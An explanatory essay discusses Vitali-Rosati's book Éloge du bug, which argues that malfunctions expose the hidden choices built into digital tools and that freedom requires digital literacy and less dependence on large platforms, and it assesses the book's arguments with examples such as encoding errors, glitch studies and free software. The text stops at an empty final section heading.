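# Marcello Vitali-Rosati's Éloge du bug: malfunction, understanding and freedom in digital life

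## Who wrote Éloge du bug, and what does it argue against?

*Éloge du bug. Être libre à l'époque du numérique* ("In Praise of the Bug: Being Free in the Digital Age") is a French-language essay on technology and freedom by Marcello Vitali-Rosati, a philosopher at the Université de Montréal. Zones, an imprint of the Paris publisher La Découverte, published it in May 2024. Vitali-Rosati argues that when phones, programs and online services work smoothly, users do not notice the choices that went into them, and that a bug makes those choices visible again. He extends the word "bug" from errors in code to any failure or resistance of a tool that interrupts its use and draws attention to the tool. He concludes that people are free in a digital world only to the extent that they understand their tools and can choose them.

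### The author and the book

Vitali-Rosati came to computers from philosophy. IGI Global's *Marcello Vitali-Rosati*, a biographical note from earlier in his career, lists four books and a doctorate from Pisa and Paris IV. The first book started from the work of the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. The second, *Corps et virtuel* (2009), drew on Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a French philosopher of bodily perception, to discuss the body and the virtual. Vitali-Rosati is now a professor in Montréal's department of French-language literatures and leads the Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities, whose members apply philosophical methods to present-day questions.

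He also makes software. According to the profile *Marcello Vitali-Rosati* by the Canada Research Chair in Digital Textualities, a post he has held, he directs the journal *Sens public* and has developed publishing platforms for journals and books, a program for editing scholarly articles, and a collaborative edition of the Codex Palatinus 23, a medieval manuscript of Greek epigrams. So he knows from experience how many decisions go into a text editor. His team's editor for scholars, Stylo, competes with Microsoft Word, one of the programs he attacks in the essay, so he also has a stake in the argument.

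Vitali-Rosati's laboratory announced in *Publication of the essay Éloge du bug* (2024) that the book would come out on 7 May, on paper and online. The bookseller legrandj.eu lists the paperback at 208 pages. Unusually for a book about software, each chapter opens with a short story, and Estelle Debouy (2024) therefore likens the book to a philosophical tale in *Elogio del bug. Ser libre en la era digital*, a review for a Uruguayan journal. The first chapter opens with Franz Kafka's *The Metamorphosis* and the second with Aladdin's lamp. The fourth, on bugs themselves, starts from Socrates in Plato's *Symposium*, a dialogue about love at a drinking party, and the last starts from *My Life and Work*, the memoir of the car maker Henry Ford. Debouy also lists Sergio Leone's western *Once Upon a Time in the West*, which by elimination opens the third chapter. The first three chapters attack smooth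 technology.

### Efficiency as the only test

In Kafka's story, the travelling salesman Gregor Samsa wakes up as a monstrous vermin and soon worries about the train he has missed. Within the hour, his firm's chief clerk is at the door to ask where he is. Opening a book on bugs with this story is also a pun. The publisher's summary, which Lévy (2024) reprinted in *Parutions récentes*, a list of new books, reminds French readers that the English word "bug" means "insect" and also "spectre" (the older sense, which survives in "bugbear").

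Debouy reads the hero's day, in which everything goes wrong, as a challenge to the imperative of efficiency, which has deep roots in our culture. Vitali-Rosati calls the technological form of this imperative the functional imperative (*impératif fonctionnel*), the demand that technology should above all work quickly, simply and without questions. The publisher illustrates it with a slogan from a smartphone advertisement, "It just works."

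Vitali-Rosati objects to treating how well a tool works as the only test it has to pass. A buyer under the functional imperative doesn't ask who else can read a program's files, what the company behind it learns about its users, or whether it suits the job as the user would describe it, because the program starts up and does something useful without those questions being answered. In Debouy's account, Vitali-Rosati's examples are electronic communication, Word, the video-meeting program Zoom, and the management of work and health data. In all of them, he regrets that people have sacrificed other things in the search for efficiency, among which Debouy names intellectual freedom and the right of access to data.

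Debouy does not explain how a word processor could limit anyone's intellectual freedom. Word lets its users type whatever they like, but its design can still influence how a student writes a thesis. The screen shows a white sheet with margins because Microsoft's designers modelled the program on office paper, so the student composes for a printer even if the thesis will only ever be a file. The buttons for bold type and letter size are easy to reach, so the student makes a chapter title by enlarging a line. The line looks like a title, but the file stores it as an ordinary paragraph with big letters, and software that builds a table of contents from the headings will leave it out. (Word has heading styles for this purpose, but users don't have to learn them.) Word also puts red lines under words missing from Microsoft's dictionary. By default it saves the text as .docx, a format Microsoft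 designed, which other programs open with varying success. This gives a supervisor who uses one of those programs a reason to buy Word.

None of this is sinister, since office documents did end up on paper when Microsoft designed the program, and .docx has been a published standard for years. But people at Microsoft made these choices and could have made others. Scholars who write in Stylo type a few plain characters to mark a line as a heading or a quotation, and decide how it looks later. This takes some learning, but it lets them see the structure of the text from the start. That is roughly what intellectual freedom can mean for a word processor. Every word processor reflects somebody's idea of what a text is, and writers who have only encountered one such idea will probably assume that all writing works that way.

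A clinic, for example, could lose access to its patients' health records. It may buy a records system because it speeds up appointments, which it does, without asking on what terms the files can be moved to another supplier. The clinic then learns those terms only when it wants to switch.

This part of the argument does not account for the many people who know what is wrong with Word but use it anyway because their journal, employer or co-author insists on .docx. Word's market position explains their behaviour, not the functional imperative, and Debouy calls both Word and Zoom monopolistic. Understanding the tool better changes little for these users until other people switch too.

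### Aladdin's lamp

According to Debouy, Vitali-Rosati explains in the second chapter why people accepted all this so easily. He compares customers of the GAFAM, the French abbreviation for Google, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon and Microsoft, to Aladdin, who gets what he asks for from the genie without having to learn how. The tools are simple and intuitive and can grant any wish, so it matters little to users what vision of the world went into them, or that each one is a black box, a system that shows what goes in and what comes out but not how it works.

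This is more than a lack of curiosity, because a wish rarely covers everything the genie has to decide in order to grant it. A teacher may simply want to hold a class remotely, but somebody has to decide who may enter the meeting, whether it is recorded and who keeps the recording, whether pupils need an account, and what happens to the attendance data. If the teacher clicks on a ready-made product, the company makes all these decisions and the teacher never thinks about them. Schools, offices and hospitals also leave such decisions to companies. Vitali-Rosati's laboratory, in announcing the book, called the result "a widespread delegation of political, ethical, cultural, and social choices to private operators".

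Delegation is not wrong in itself, and people are right to leave their teeth to dentists and their bridges to engineers. But a dentist can lose their licence, and patients know that they have handed something over. Hardly anyone who opens a free e-mail account thinks they are handing anything over, and the comparison with Aladdin captures this well. A later episode of the tale fits even better. The magician gets the lamp by walking through the streets offering new lamps for old, and Aladdin's wife, who doesn't know what the old one does, gladly makes the exchange.

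Comparing Google and Meta to a genie is too generous to them in one respect. A genie serves whoever holds the lamp, but these companies earn most of their money from advertisers, whose wishes don't always match the user's.

How little users understand their devices is an empirical question, and the available evidence is thin. In *Facile à utiliser, Bug ou Feature?* (2023), a post on a French site for Linux users, a writer using the name FDF complains that most pupils at a lycée cannot tell a file from a running program, though they use phones and tablets all the time. The post gives a vivid example of ease without understanding, but one pseudonymous complaint on a site for enthusiasts cannot support a claim about a generation.

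In an interview with the magazine *Usbek & Rica*, which his laboratory excerpted in *Interview with Marcello Vitali-Rosati on Usbek&Rica* (2024), Vitali-Rosati calls for several digital worlds and several paradigms for interpreting the world. He rejects the idea of replacing a digital "bad guy" with a "good guy". His complaint is therefore not mainly about a particular company's bad conduct, since even a well-behaved monopoly would leave everyone with one way of writing, meeting and searching.

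### Talk of weightless machines

In the third chapter, Vitali-Rosati examines how people talk about digital technology. They say that files are in "the cloud", offices are going "paperless" and friends meet in "virtual" space. He calls this the rhetoric of immateriality, which presents digital technology as weightless and so hides its machines, formats, labour and owners.

Such talk certainly contradicts the facts. The campaigning association Attac lists the internet's physical parts: computers, smartphones, cables, optical fibres and data centres, along with the raw materials and electronic components that go into them. The student's thesis is physical too. Matthew Kirschenbaum, a historian of word processing, has analysed the marks that digital writing leaves on hard drives. The introduction to *'This strange process of typing on a glowing glass screen'*, an interview with him, summarises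 his view of the computer as a writing technology in which matter and code depend on each other, from differences in voltage to the symbols the writer types.

People who forget this and think of their photographs as simply "in the cloud" have no reason to ask whose building stores them, which country's courts can order their release, or how much electricity the building uses. According to the publisher, a discourse that promises to free us from all material tasks ends by making us servants of a handful of platforms. People who no longer keep their own files or repair their own machines depend on someone who does, and as they lose the skill they become less able to manage alone. This is why Vitali-Rosati, as Debouy reports, holds that real freedom lies partly in reclaiming technology as a material thing.

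Vitali-Rosati traces this habit of mind to a culture that, in Debouy's summary, has despised matter since Plato. The *Phaedo* gives this some support, since Plato has Socrates describe the body as an obstacle to knowledge, which resembles the notion that information is the real thing and hardware is only packaging. But the history is much less continuous than the summary suggests. Epicurus, whom Vitali-Rosati follows in his last chapter, taught that everything consists of atoms and void, and his school lasted for centuries after Plato. A more mundane explanation for "the cloud" is that weightless things are easier to sell. The argument about servers and their owners does not depend on Plato.

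### The case for tools that just work

Tools that just work have greatly benefited many people, and any criticism of them has to account for that. *The Humanities in the digital*, a chapter that also reports warnings about the digital transformation, lists the benefits people hailed in it: faster innovation and growth, higher productivity, simpler services, and less time and money spent on development. A grandmother with no training can see her grandchildren abroad by touching a picture on a screen. A nurse at the end of a shift wants the form to go through. Both have limited time, and learning how the tool works would leave them less of it for things they care about more. A choice that the user never sees may also be good. For example, a phone that installs security updates automatically protects an owner who would never have installed them. And nobody, including philosophers of technology,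 understands more than a small part of the machines they depend on.

Vitali-Rosati's answer, in Debouy's account, is that users are truly free only if they can understand and choose their digital environment and state their own needs critically, an ability he calls digital literacy. By that standard, the grandmother saves time but gives up some freedom, a loss that can't be measured in hours. The tool met her need as a company had defined it, and she can't tell whether she would have defined it differently. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks efficiency is enough to justify the tool. It is less help to the nurse, who may agree with all of it but still have only ten minutes.

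Vitali-Rosati's attack also combines two different complaints. The first is that a few private companies make choices that ought to belong to everyone. The second is that a tool that never fails never gives its user an occasion to think. Only the second could apply to the web browser Firefox and the messaging app Signal, which work smoothly from the first use but are free software, meaning that anyone may run, study, change and share them. If the problem is who owns the tools, programs like these are a good part of the solution, and making them smoother would make them better. To justify praising the bug, Vitali-Rosati must also assume that smoothness does harm even in a program nobody has reason to distrust, and that a breakdown can teach its user something a working tool would not.

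## How is a malfunction supposed to reveal how a system works?

Vitali-Rosati takes up bugs themselves in his fourth chapter. According to Debouy, he holds that when a tool breaks, becomes complex or even turns useless, we have to pay attention to it. The publisher adds that the bug pushes people to open the black box. Together these claims give an argument in five steps:

1. While a tool works, its user attends to the task and does not notice the tool.
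2. A failure interrupts the task.
3. The interruption turns the user's attention to the tool.
4. The user starts to ask how people made the tool, and for whom.
5. The answers show that they could have made it otherwise.

Most of these steps are claims about what people do when something breaks, and people respond in many different ways, such as opening the machine or restarting it and carrying on.

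### Insects, spectres and Socrates

The blurb reprinted on legrandj.eu describes the bug as both inhabiting and haunting the machine, which draws on both senses of the English word. Vitali-Rosati tells the word's history in *Bug* (2024), an episode of the podcast High Theory. According to the summary by New Books Network, which carries the episode, the computer bug takes its name from an older engineering term for mechanical failure, and the insect was named after the spectre. Etymologists are not sure that the insect and the spectre are connected in this way.

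A listener called ufuksfk (2024) posted notes, apparently on this episode, that include the famous story of the moth. In 1947 the Harvard Mark II, an early computer, failed, and its operators found a moth inside. The logbook records it as the "first actual case of bug being found". *Of Mice Moths and Men Machines* points out that the joke depends on engineers already calling defects bugs, and the listener's notes mention that Edison had used the word for mechanical problems. The moth is close to an ideal case for Vitali-Rosati, since the machine stopped and people opened it and found the cause. But those people ran the computer for a living and knew what its insides should look like.

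The chapter begins with an episode in which Socrates "fails" ("Sócrates falla" in the Spanish translation of Debouy's review) or, in the book's vocabulary, bugs. Debouy does not say which episode, but two in Plato's *Symposium* fit. In the first, Socrates is walking to dinner at the poet Agathon's house when he falls behind, lost in thought. A slave finds him standing in a neighbour's porch, but he won't come when called. His companion Aristodemus tells the others to leave him alone because he often does this, and Socrates arrives when dinner is half over. In the second, the politician Alcibiades recalls a military campaign on which Socrates stood thinking in one spot from one dawn to the next, while other soldiers brought their bedding outside to see how long he would last.

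In both scenes someone drops an ordinary task in order to think, which doesn't show that an interruption makes other people think. Socrates also interrupts the evening for Agathon's guests, and they start eating. When he arrives, Agathon asks him to sit beside him so that he can share in whatever wisdom came to Socrates in the porch. Socrates replies that it would be nice if wisdom flowed from the fuller person to the emptier one, like water along a thread of wool.

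Vitali-Rosati also compares the bug to Socrates' daimon, the inner sign that held him back. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates describes it as a voice he has heard since childhood, which turns him away from things he is about to do and never urges him on. Plato does not mention it in the porch scene. A passage in the *Phaedrus* suits the book much better. Socrates is about to cross a stream and leave when the sign comes, and he seems to hear a voice forbidding him to go until he has atoned for an offence against the divine. He decides that the offence was the speech he has just made, which insulted the god of love, so he stays and makes a better one. The sign stops him and warns him that something is wrong, but he has to work out for himself what it is, which is roughly what Vitali-Rosati expects of a user who meets a bug.

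The comparison fails on an important point, because nobody has reason to trust a bug as Socrates trusts his sign. He takes its silence on the day of his trial as evidence that death is nothing bad, whereas a bug interrupts sensible actions as readily as foolish ones. The listener's notes also record the claim that the bug is philosophy, "something that comes from outside", but people already disputed in antiquity whether the daimon came from outside. According to the introduction to Arbre d'Or's *Le Démon de Socrate*, some speakers in Plutarch's dialogue on the subject believe in a real spirit at Socrates' side, while others think the sign was simply his own sharp judgement. If the second group were right, critical thinking produced the interruption, which is the reverse of the order given in the book.

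### A French word in the wrong code

Debouy reports a more technical example from the chapter, in which a browser shows "Ã©dition" where the page should read "édition". Computers store text as numbers, and an encoding is the rule that matches numbers to characters. ASCII, an American standard from 1963, had room for 128 codes, which were used for the English alphabet, digits, punctuation and commands for machines such as teleprinters, but not for accented letters. Latin-1, a later standard for western European languages, doubled the number of codes to 256 and assigned 233 to é. UTF-8, which almost all websites now use, covers nearly every script in the world. It stores each ASCII character in one byte (eight binary digits) and every other character in two to four bytes.

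| Encoding | Bytes for d | Bytes for é |
|---|---|---|
| ASCII | 64 | none |
| Latin-1 | 64 | E9 |
| UTF-8 | 64 | C3 A9 |

The table gives the bytes in hexadecimal, or base 16. To get the two bytes for é, UTF-8 software writes 233 as an eleven-digit binary number, 00011101001, and splits it into 00011 and 101001. It puts 110 in front of the first piece, to mark the start of a two-byte character, and 10 in front of the second, to mark a continuation. The results are 11000011 and 10101001, or C3 and A9. A browser that expects Latin-1 reads these bytes as two separate characters, Ã for C3 and © for A9. The other six letters of the word display correctly because Latin-1 and UTF-8 both kept ASCII's numbers.

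On a test version of the Italian magazine Doppiozero's website, an essay on AI and the human mind has the same fault throughout. The French philosopher André Gorz appears as "AndrÃ© Gorz", and the Italian word "è" ("is") as "Ã¨". An Italian could still read the whole essay with only mild irritation.

In Debouy's account, the book infers from the garbled word that French accents did not fit the first encodings because English dominates digital environments. The history supports this fairly well. An English page without accents or typographic extras consists of the same bytes in all three encodings, so its readers will hardly ever see this fault, whereas in French it can garble the first letter of an ordinary word. The table could also have been different, since France's own seven-bit standard put é where ASCII has an opening curly bracket, which suited people writing French but annoyed programmers.

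But the garbled word is poor evidence for any of this. Its immediate cause is that one program wrote UTF-8 and another read it as Latin-1, usually because somebody forgot to declare the page's encoding or declared the wrong one. Both encodings include é, so a reader who concluded from the screen that computers can't handle French would be mistaken. A webmaster could correct the declaration without having heard of ASCII. People need to know some history to connect "Ã©" with the dominance of English. Vitali-Rosati provides that history, but it would be just as true if the browser had displayed the page correctly.

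Another difficulty is that nobody normally chooses a programming bug, so it is odd to expect one to reveal what the makers chose. In this example, the mistake was a missing or false declaration, while an American committee had made the choice decades earlier. The mistake matters only because it leads an inquisitive person back to that choice, and many mistakes don't lead to one. If a program crashes because a tired programmer typed a plus for a minus, the user who tracks down the cause finds only a typing error.

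### What shows on the screen and what went wrong

Even an inquisitive user sees only the result of an error, which may look nothing like its cause. Iacobone (2023) builds a theory on this difference in *Parasites at Work*, an essay on art made from malfunctions. She calls the hidden cause in the code the bug and its perceptible effect the glitch. Vitali-Rosati uses "bug" for both, but the garbled "Ã©dition" is a glitch by Iacobone's definitions.

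One of Iacobone's examples is a series by the artist Jérémie Queyras, who downloaded 3D models that volunteers had built from tourists' photographs of destroyed monuments. He pasted a passage from *Hamlet* into the code of the file for a statue called the Lion of Mosul, and the lion came out deformed and brightly coloured. Nobody looking at it could guess that the added text was the cause, and Iacobone concludes that a glitch never looks like the bug behind it.

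This counts against the idea that a failure turns attention to how a tool works, because the user's attention goes to the coloured lion. But it doesn't refute the idea, because an effect can reveal its cause without resembling it, as smoke reveals fire. The garbled letters Ã and © look nothing like a missing encoding declaration, yet anyone with the two code tables can work backwards from them to the bytes C3 and A9, and from there to é. Iacobone compares the glitch to a symptom, and doctors learn to work back from symptoms to causes through years of training.

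She also writes that a glitch opens up the machine and reveals its materiality and the politics that go with it. This is compatible with what she says about the lion, because the two claims concern different kinds of knowledge. Someone who sees the broken lion learns that the image is a file and that people can tamper with files, but not what happened inside this one. The general lesson is useful against the rhetoric of immateriality because it reminds people that something lies behind the picture. To open a black box, they would also need to know what happened in the particular case.

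### Users who notice the algorithm

Meunier, Ricci and colleagues (2019), in *Les glitchs, ces moments où les algorithmes tremblent*, studied ordinary users rather than artists. They collected about a hundred posts, mostly complaints or jokes, in which Twitter users described an algorithm surprising them. One user found that three of the four top stories Apple News had picked for him were of national or international importance, while the fourth reported that a hairdresser's in the small town of Mézières-sur-Couesnon had changed hands. He could see that some calculation had selected the story for him, but he couldn't find out which. The researchers use glitches to show the many situations in which algorithms enter people's lives, and accept that the workings of those algorithms will stay hidden.

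Their article supports the claim that people overlook tools that work. It cites one study of Facebook users who did not know that an algorithm sorted their news feed, and another of users who knew but couldn't necessarily say how it worked. It also weakens the link between a tool failing and people noticing it, because the researchers also count it as a glitch when an algorithm exceeds its user's expectations. One post in their collection praises and thanks the platforms. Even when nothing has broken, a recommendation that fits a little too well can make people wonder what a company knows about them.

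Difficult tools can also go unnoticed. In the abstract for his 2023 talk "If It Is 'Intuitive', It Is Dumb", Vitali-Rosati argued that an intuitive tool involves no reflection (Écritures numériques, *Keynote Speaker Conference at the Université catholique de l'Ouest*, 2023). But tools also become intuitive through use. A programmer who has typed commands into a black window for twenty years gives the window no more thought than a teenager gives a phone. This supports the book's argument, since it explains how smoothness could dull people's thinking even in free software that they had to work hard to learn.

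One case in the collection reveals more than the researchers claim. On a Saturday in 2019, "yellow vest" protesters besieged and wrecked Le Fouquet's, a brasserie on the Champs-Élysées, while Google Maps showed the place as packed. Anyone who sees the screenshot can guess that the feature detects people in and around the building, presumably by their phones, and assumes they are customers. Meunier and colleagues explain that algorithms depend on such approximations, treating a click as a sign of interest, for example, or the share of flesh colour in a photograph as a sign of nudity. When an approximation fails in public, people can sometimes see what it was. They still don't see the code, but they have learned something about how the system works without an expert's help.

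The web developer Eric Meyer worked out even more. In 2014 Facebook's automatic "year in review" showed him pictures of a close relative who had died of cancer that year. He wrote that its designers had imagined a happy user with a good life and had not thought enough about people who had had a bad year. Vitali-Rosati's argument needs users to ask whom a system was made for, and Meyer answered that question without seeing any code. He was also an influential professional who knew how designers plan for an imaginary user. As far as anyone could tell, the program had done what its makers built it to do, so it had no bug by the programmer's definition. Cases like this one justify Vitali-Rosati's wide definition of a bug.

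Learning about software from its failures can be unpleasant, and sometimes dangerous. In December 2017, when wildfires surrounded Los Angeles, navigation apps directed drivers to roads with little traffic. The roads were empty because the neighbourhoods were on fire, and the police asked drivers to stop using the apps. The episode clearly shows that the apps treated an empty road as a good road. But most of the people able to reflect on this were reading about it somewhere safe, while drivers on burning streets needed a way out. Praise for the failure would have to consider the people it endangered as well as those who learned from it.

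People often need someone to explain larger-scale failures to them. In *In Praise of Glitches*, Arbesman recalls the 2021 outage at Fastly, a company that stores copies of web pages and delivers them for sites including CNN, Reddit and *The New York Times*. Many people learned from the outage that such a company existed, but most of those affected saw only a terse error message and had to get the explanation from the news. Arbesman adds that people need to be attuned to glitches to learn from them. When a programming mistake by the writer Clifford Pickover produced pictures resembling microbes, he kept them because he found them interesting, where someone else might have corrected the code and forgotten about it.

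### Adding bugs on purpose

The French artist Louis Frehring thinks failures are useful enough to cause on purpose. In *The Rebugging Manifesto*, a nine-minute lecture he performed at a festival in Linz two years before Vitali-Rosati's book, Frehring (2022) argues that developers should put small bugs back into software that runs too smoothly. He admits that the idea began mostly as a joke. The bugs would be almost imperceptible, annoying enough to make a user curious but too slight to spoil the program. He bases this on his own experience. He started by installing a driver (the software that lets a computer use a device such as a printer), went on to edit a configuration file, and ended up writing his own applications, going deeper each time because something had not worked.

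Frehring told his audience he expected that others there had followed similar paths. He was probably right, because the festival was for people who like taking computers apart. People whom a faulty driver had put off computers for good were unlikely to attend.

His second argument is better. He defines a bug as a gap between expectations and reality, so whether something is a bug depends on whose expectations count. He imagines an app that quietly rounds up every purchase, which the customer would call a bug and an unscrupulous chief executive would call an optimisation. For Frehring, Facebook's trackers are bugs, although they do what Facebook wants. This explains more clearly than anything in Debouy's summary how a malfunction could be political, since people who argue over whether something is a fault are arguing over what the program is for. But a customer who never checks the receipts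 will never notice the rounding, and the most harmful failures may not interrupt anything.

Planting bugs would undermine the rest of the argument. A developer who hides a fault in a program for the user's own good makes a choice for that user without asking, which is what Vitali-Rosati accuses the GAFAM companies of doing. A user who investigated the fault would learn only that someone had put it there. But Frehring limits the proposal mainly to proprietary software, says he is not directly calling for sabotage, and says he would love a world without bugs if he thought one was near. That leaves his advice to think before fixing or reporting a bug, in case someone is using it, which is much easier to accept.

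### Forced to think, or free to?

Vitali-Rosati can answer some of these objections by claiming less. In Debouy's summary, bugs "force" us to take the time to think. Taken literally, this is false, because people can restart a faulty printer without thinking about why it failed. In the New Books Network description, the bug only "enables" critical thinking to emerge. The garbled word, the hairdresser's and the crowded brasserie all fit this weaker claim, since they give people an opportunity to think even if most ignore it.

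Another reply in the same description is that a bug can make people question the task as well as the tool, which takes no technical knowledge. When a video call fails for the third time, the participants may ask whether they needed a meeting, much as Socrates interrupted his walk to dinner when he stopped in the porch. The question may be worth asking, but a power cut would have prompted it too, and it doesn't explain how the video program works.

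This is circular, because people are supposed to gain digital literacy by following up failures but need some literacy before they can follow one up. Vitali-Rosati's remedy is to stop relying on accidents. In the abstract of an earlier talk, Écritures numériques' *Digital Humanities Conference Series* (2022), he praised design that is "non-intuitive, ugly, and complicated" as the groundwork for literacy, and in the book he likewise counts complexity among the things that make people notice a tool. A difficult tool with a manual and other users to ask can give a beginner both the questions and the means of answering them, without breaking. This is a more plausible way to learn than waiting for "Ã©dition" to appear, but it depends rather little on bugs and takes much longer. Frehring started young and progressed from the driver to his own applications one problem at a time, on a machine he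 was allowed to change.

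## What does freedom require of the user, and who can meet the demand?

Vitali-Rosati's idea of freedom is close to having a machine that its owner may change. Debouy reports this idea in two forms. The first is that freedom means depending as little as possible on the technologies of the big digital companies. The second is that truly free users must be able to understand and choose their digital environment and to state their needs critically. These usually go together, but a person can meet one condition without the other. A retired farmer with a landline and a radio doesn't depend on Google but doesn't understand it either. An engineer may know exactly what Word does to a file and still have to use it every day because her employer requires it.

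The two forms are compatible if understanding lets people keep their independence. The farmer never decided to avoid Google, and if his bank closes its branch and tells him to install an app, he won't know what he is agreeing to. The stress on dependence also recalls the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master can change his mind. By that reasoning, a generous free e-mail service limits its users' freedom if the provider can rewrite the terms at will and the users have no alternative.

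Vitali-Rosati treats understanding as necessary for true freedom, not just helpful, since in Debouy's account users *must* be able to understand their tools. Users must also be able to choose, which the engineer can't, and the third chapter adds that real freedom lies partly in taking back technology as a material thing. Someone could know how data centres work, for example, and still have no say over the machines that store their photographs.

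Vitali-Rosati's claim that freedom requires understanding would leave almost nobody free if it meant that users must know how the code works. The claim is reasonable if they need only know enough to judge whether a tool suits their purposes, because someone who can't tell two programs apart has no basis for choosing between them.

### Asking what a tool is for

Free users need digital literacy, and part of it takes no technical skill. In *Pour une multiplicité d'écrans*, an essay that refers readers to the book for a fuller analysis, Vitali-Rosati complains that universities bought Zoom during the pandemic without asking what they needed. People who say that Zoom "works better" don't ask what it works better for. He compares software to rooms. A lecture theatre lets a crowd hear one professor but discourages the crowd from talking, and the same professor will teach a different class when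 sitting among students at a ring of tables. Zoom, he argues, reproduces the business meeting, and nobody seems to have asked whether that suits a thesis defence.

Vitali-Rosati's evidence about Zoom is weaker than the comparison. He says its "attention tracking" let employers check whether employees looked away from the screen. The feature registered only whether the Zoom window was in front of other windows, and the company removed it in April 2020. A university that had asked "what for?" might still have bought Zoom, to reach three hundred students on poor connections. But it would have known why, and it might have looked for something else for its seminars. In the same essay, he borrows Martin Heidegger's example of a broken hammer, which prompts the worker to ask why they were hammering. A university can ask why it holds its meetings without waiting for its software to fail.

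Other parts of digital literacy do need teaching. The Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities' *Débugue tes humanités ! (Debug Your Humanities!)* (2023) announces eight free two-hour workshops for humanities scholars. They begin with where files are on a computer and how to use the terminal, a window for typing commands. Later sessions cover file formats, saving a copy of a web page, and turning an Excel table into a plain file that almost any program can read. In the third session, on marking up text by its meaning, a student who makes chapter titles by enlarging the letters would learn why software doesn't recognise them as headings.

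In autumn 2024 the laboratory also offered a workshop on the programming language Python and its philosophical assumptions. Python is a good subject for such a workshop because its community has a list of maxims, one of which is that there should preferably be only one obvious way to do a thing. That is sensible advice for people who have to read each other's code, but it is nearly the opposite of what Vitali-Rosati wants for digital life as a whole.

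### Ford's car and Epicurus' garden

The last chapter contrasts two routes to freedom. Henry Ford, in Debouy's summary, believed that people become free by depending on machines. Ford does argue in his memoir that machines are useful only because they free people to live, by doing the drudgery and leaving time for trees and birds. Vitali-Rosati prefers the approach of Epicurus, who lived with friends and pupils in a garden outside Athens and taught them to separate the desires they needed to satisfy from those they could drop. In a surviving Epicurean saying, freedom is the greatest fruit of self-sufficiency, an idea very close to that of depending on Google as little as possible.

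Ford is less opposed to Vitali-Rosati than this suggests. In his memoir, he also wrote that people must understand machines better if they want time for the trees, and that he meant to make the Model T so simple that nobody could fail to understand it. Its owners could replace many parts without special skill. A phone with a glued-in battery is simple in another way, because its owner doesn't have to understand how it works. Vitali-Rosati objects to the phone's kind of simplicity, and nothing in his argument requires him to object to Ford's. The two men do disagree about variety, since Ford wrote in the same memoir that customers could have a car in any colour so long as it was black.

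Vitali-Rosati calls his alternative a "digital garden", a space that a community tends and lives in. Since more and more of our surroundings are digital, he proposes that we arrange them as we arrange our homes, choosing connections, devices, applications and platforms that suit our needs and our view of the world.

A choir, for example, has scores, rehearsal dates and recordings to share. It could open a Facebook group in five minutes. Or it could rent a small server, install free programs for files and calendars, and decide for itself who may hear the recordings and when to delete them. Somebody then has to install the updates, and if the same member always does it, the choir depends on him instead of Meta. That is still an improvement, because the others can raise disagreements with him in person, but they should probably train a second person.

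### Linux and free software

Free software suits such a garden because its licences let users alter it. *40 ans pour l'informatique libre* (sbillois, 2025), a post marking the Free Software Foundation's fortieth anniversary, lists the freedoms to run, study, share and improve a program. These are permissions, and permission to study code is of little use to someone who can't read it.

Debouy reports an example that needs much less skill. Anyone who switches to Linux has to learn what a "distribution" is. Linux itself is only a kernel, the core program that allocates the processor, memory and devices to other programs. A distribution combines this kernel with an installer, a desktop, applications and a system for updates. Volunteers with an elected leader make Debian, while the company Canonical makes Ubuntu, which is based on Debian. A newcomer has to choose a distribution, and so learns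 that an operating system is a bundle of parts which different people put together for different reasons. Someone who buys a laptop with Windows preinstalled has no need to learn this.

The newcomer learns this by having to choose, even if nothing breaks. Debouy again writes that the system "forces" us to understand, but many newcomers simply install what a friend recommends. Android phones also run on the Linux kernel, so billions of people use it without ever having heard of a distribution. They don't learn the same lesson, because the free software on their phones came preinstalled and they didn't have to choose it.

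Choosing free software doesn't necessarily reduce dependence on the GAFAM companies either. In *Les deux critiques*, Broca finds it intriguing that free software is now central to the internet economy and that Google, Amazon and Facebook use it. Capitalism seems to have absorbed a fairly radical criticism of itself, as the sociologists Luc Boltanski and Ève Chiapello say it regularly does. If the choir rents its server from Amazon, its recordings will still be on Amazon's machines, even though its programs are free. The licence determines what people may do with the code, but their freedom also depends on who runs it.

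### Several digital worlds

Vitali-Rosati hopes for several digital worlds rather than a single good one, so he does not want everyone to move to Linux. In his essay on screens, he argues that advertisers and reviewers rank products on a single scale of speed and ease, on which the iPhone 8 beats the iPhone 7 and the next model will beat both. This leaves no room for tools that differ because their users want different things. He notices the same narrowing in language when people ask whether to meet in person or "on Zoom", as if no other video-meeting program existed. He names Jitsi, Jami and BigBlueButton as programs that create different spaces, and his laboratory runs its own workshops on Jitsi.

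This preference for variety protects him from the charge that he wants to impose his own taste for plain text on everybody. But variety also causes problems like the garbled "Ã©dition", which was fixed by nearly all websites adopting a single encoding. Similarly, people can e-mail each other from hundreds of different programs because all of these follow the same delivery rules. Several digital worlds therefore need some shared rules, or their users can't talk to each other. Vitali-Rosati could accept this without giving up much, since his complaint is about the spaces in which people write and meet, and common formats make it easier to move between them.

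### Time, skill and trust

Learning to tend a digital garden takes time and skill, and people have very unequal amounts of both. Guichard (2015) suggests that digitally literate people are more common in disciplines that rely heavily on computers and networks. He contrasts them with the general public, since their technical culture equips them to criticise the internet. If freedom requires literacy, programmers and philosophers who run software laboratories will be the first to have it.

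Vitali-Rosati's own response is practical. The workshops are free, open to everyone and also online. Sixteen hours is not much for a doctoral student, but the sessions run on Tuesdays from one to three in the afternoon, when a nurse is probably at work. A better reply has to be reconstructed from his views. Only a minority could once read and write, and the usual conclusion was that schools should teach everyone, not that literacy had nothing to do with freedom. By the same reasoning, the demand shifts from users to schools and employers, who would have to give the nurse paid hours to learn, or at least ask nurses what they need before buying the form.

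Even people with plenty of time have to trust experts. The Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines of code, and nobody has read and understood them all. In March 2024 the programmer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor hidden in XZ Utils, a free compression program found in most Linux distributions. This incident supports the book's praise of bugs better than the moth in the Harvard computer does, because a small delay exposed a backdoor that its author had worked hard to conceal, and Freund could investigate because he had access to the code. But everyone else relied on Freund, and the backdoor got in because a helpful stranger had spent about two years earning the trust of the program's maintainer.

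The phrase "as little as possible" implies that some dependence will remain, so Vitali-Rosati isn't asking anyone to read the kernel's source code. The rest of the answer is again a reconstruction. Free software lets people independent of a program's makers inspect it, and lets users switch to someone else's version if they stop trusting the makers. Users then need to understand who has checked a tool and what those people stand to gain, as patients do with doctors. This demands less than understanding how the tool works, and far more people could do it.

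### Living without a smartphone

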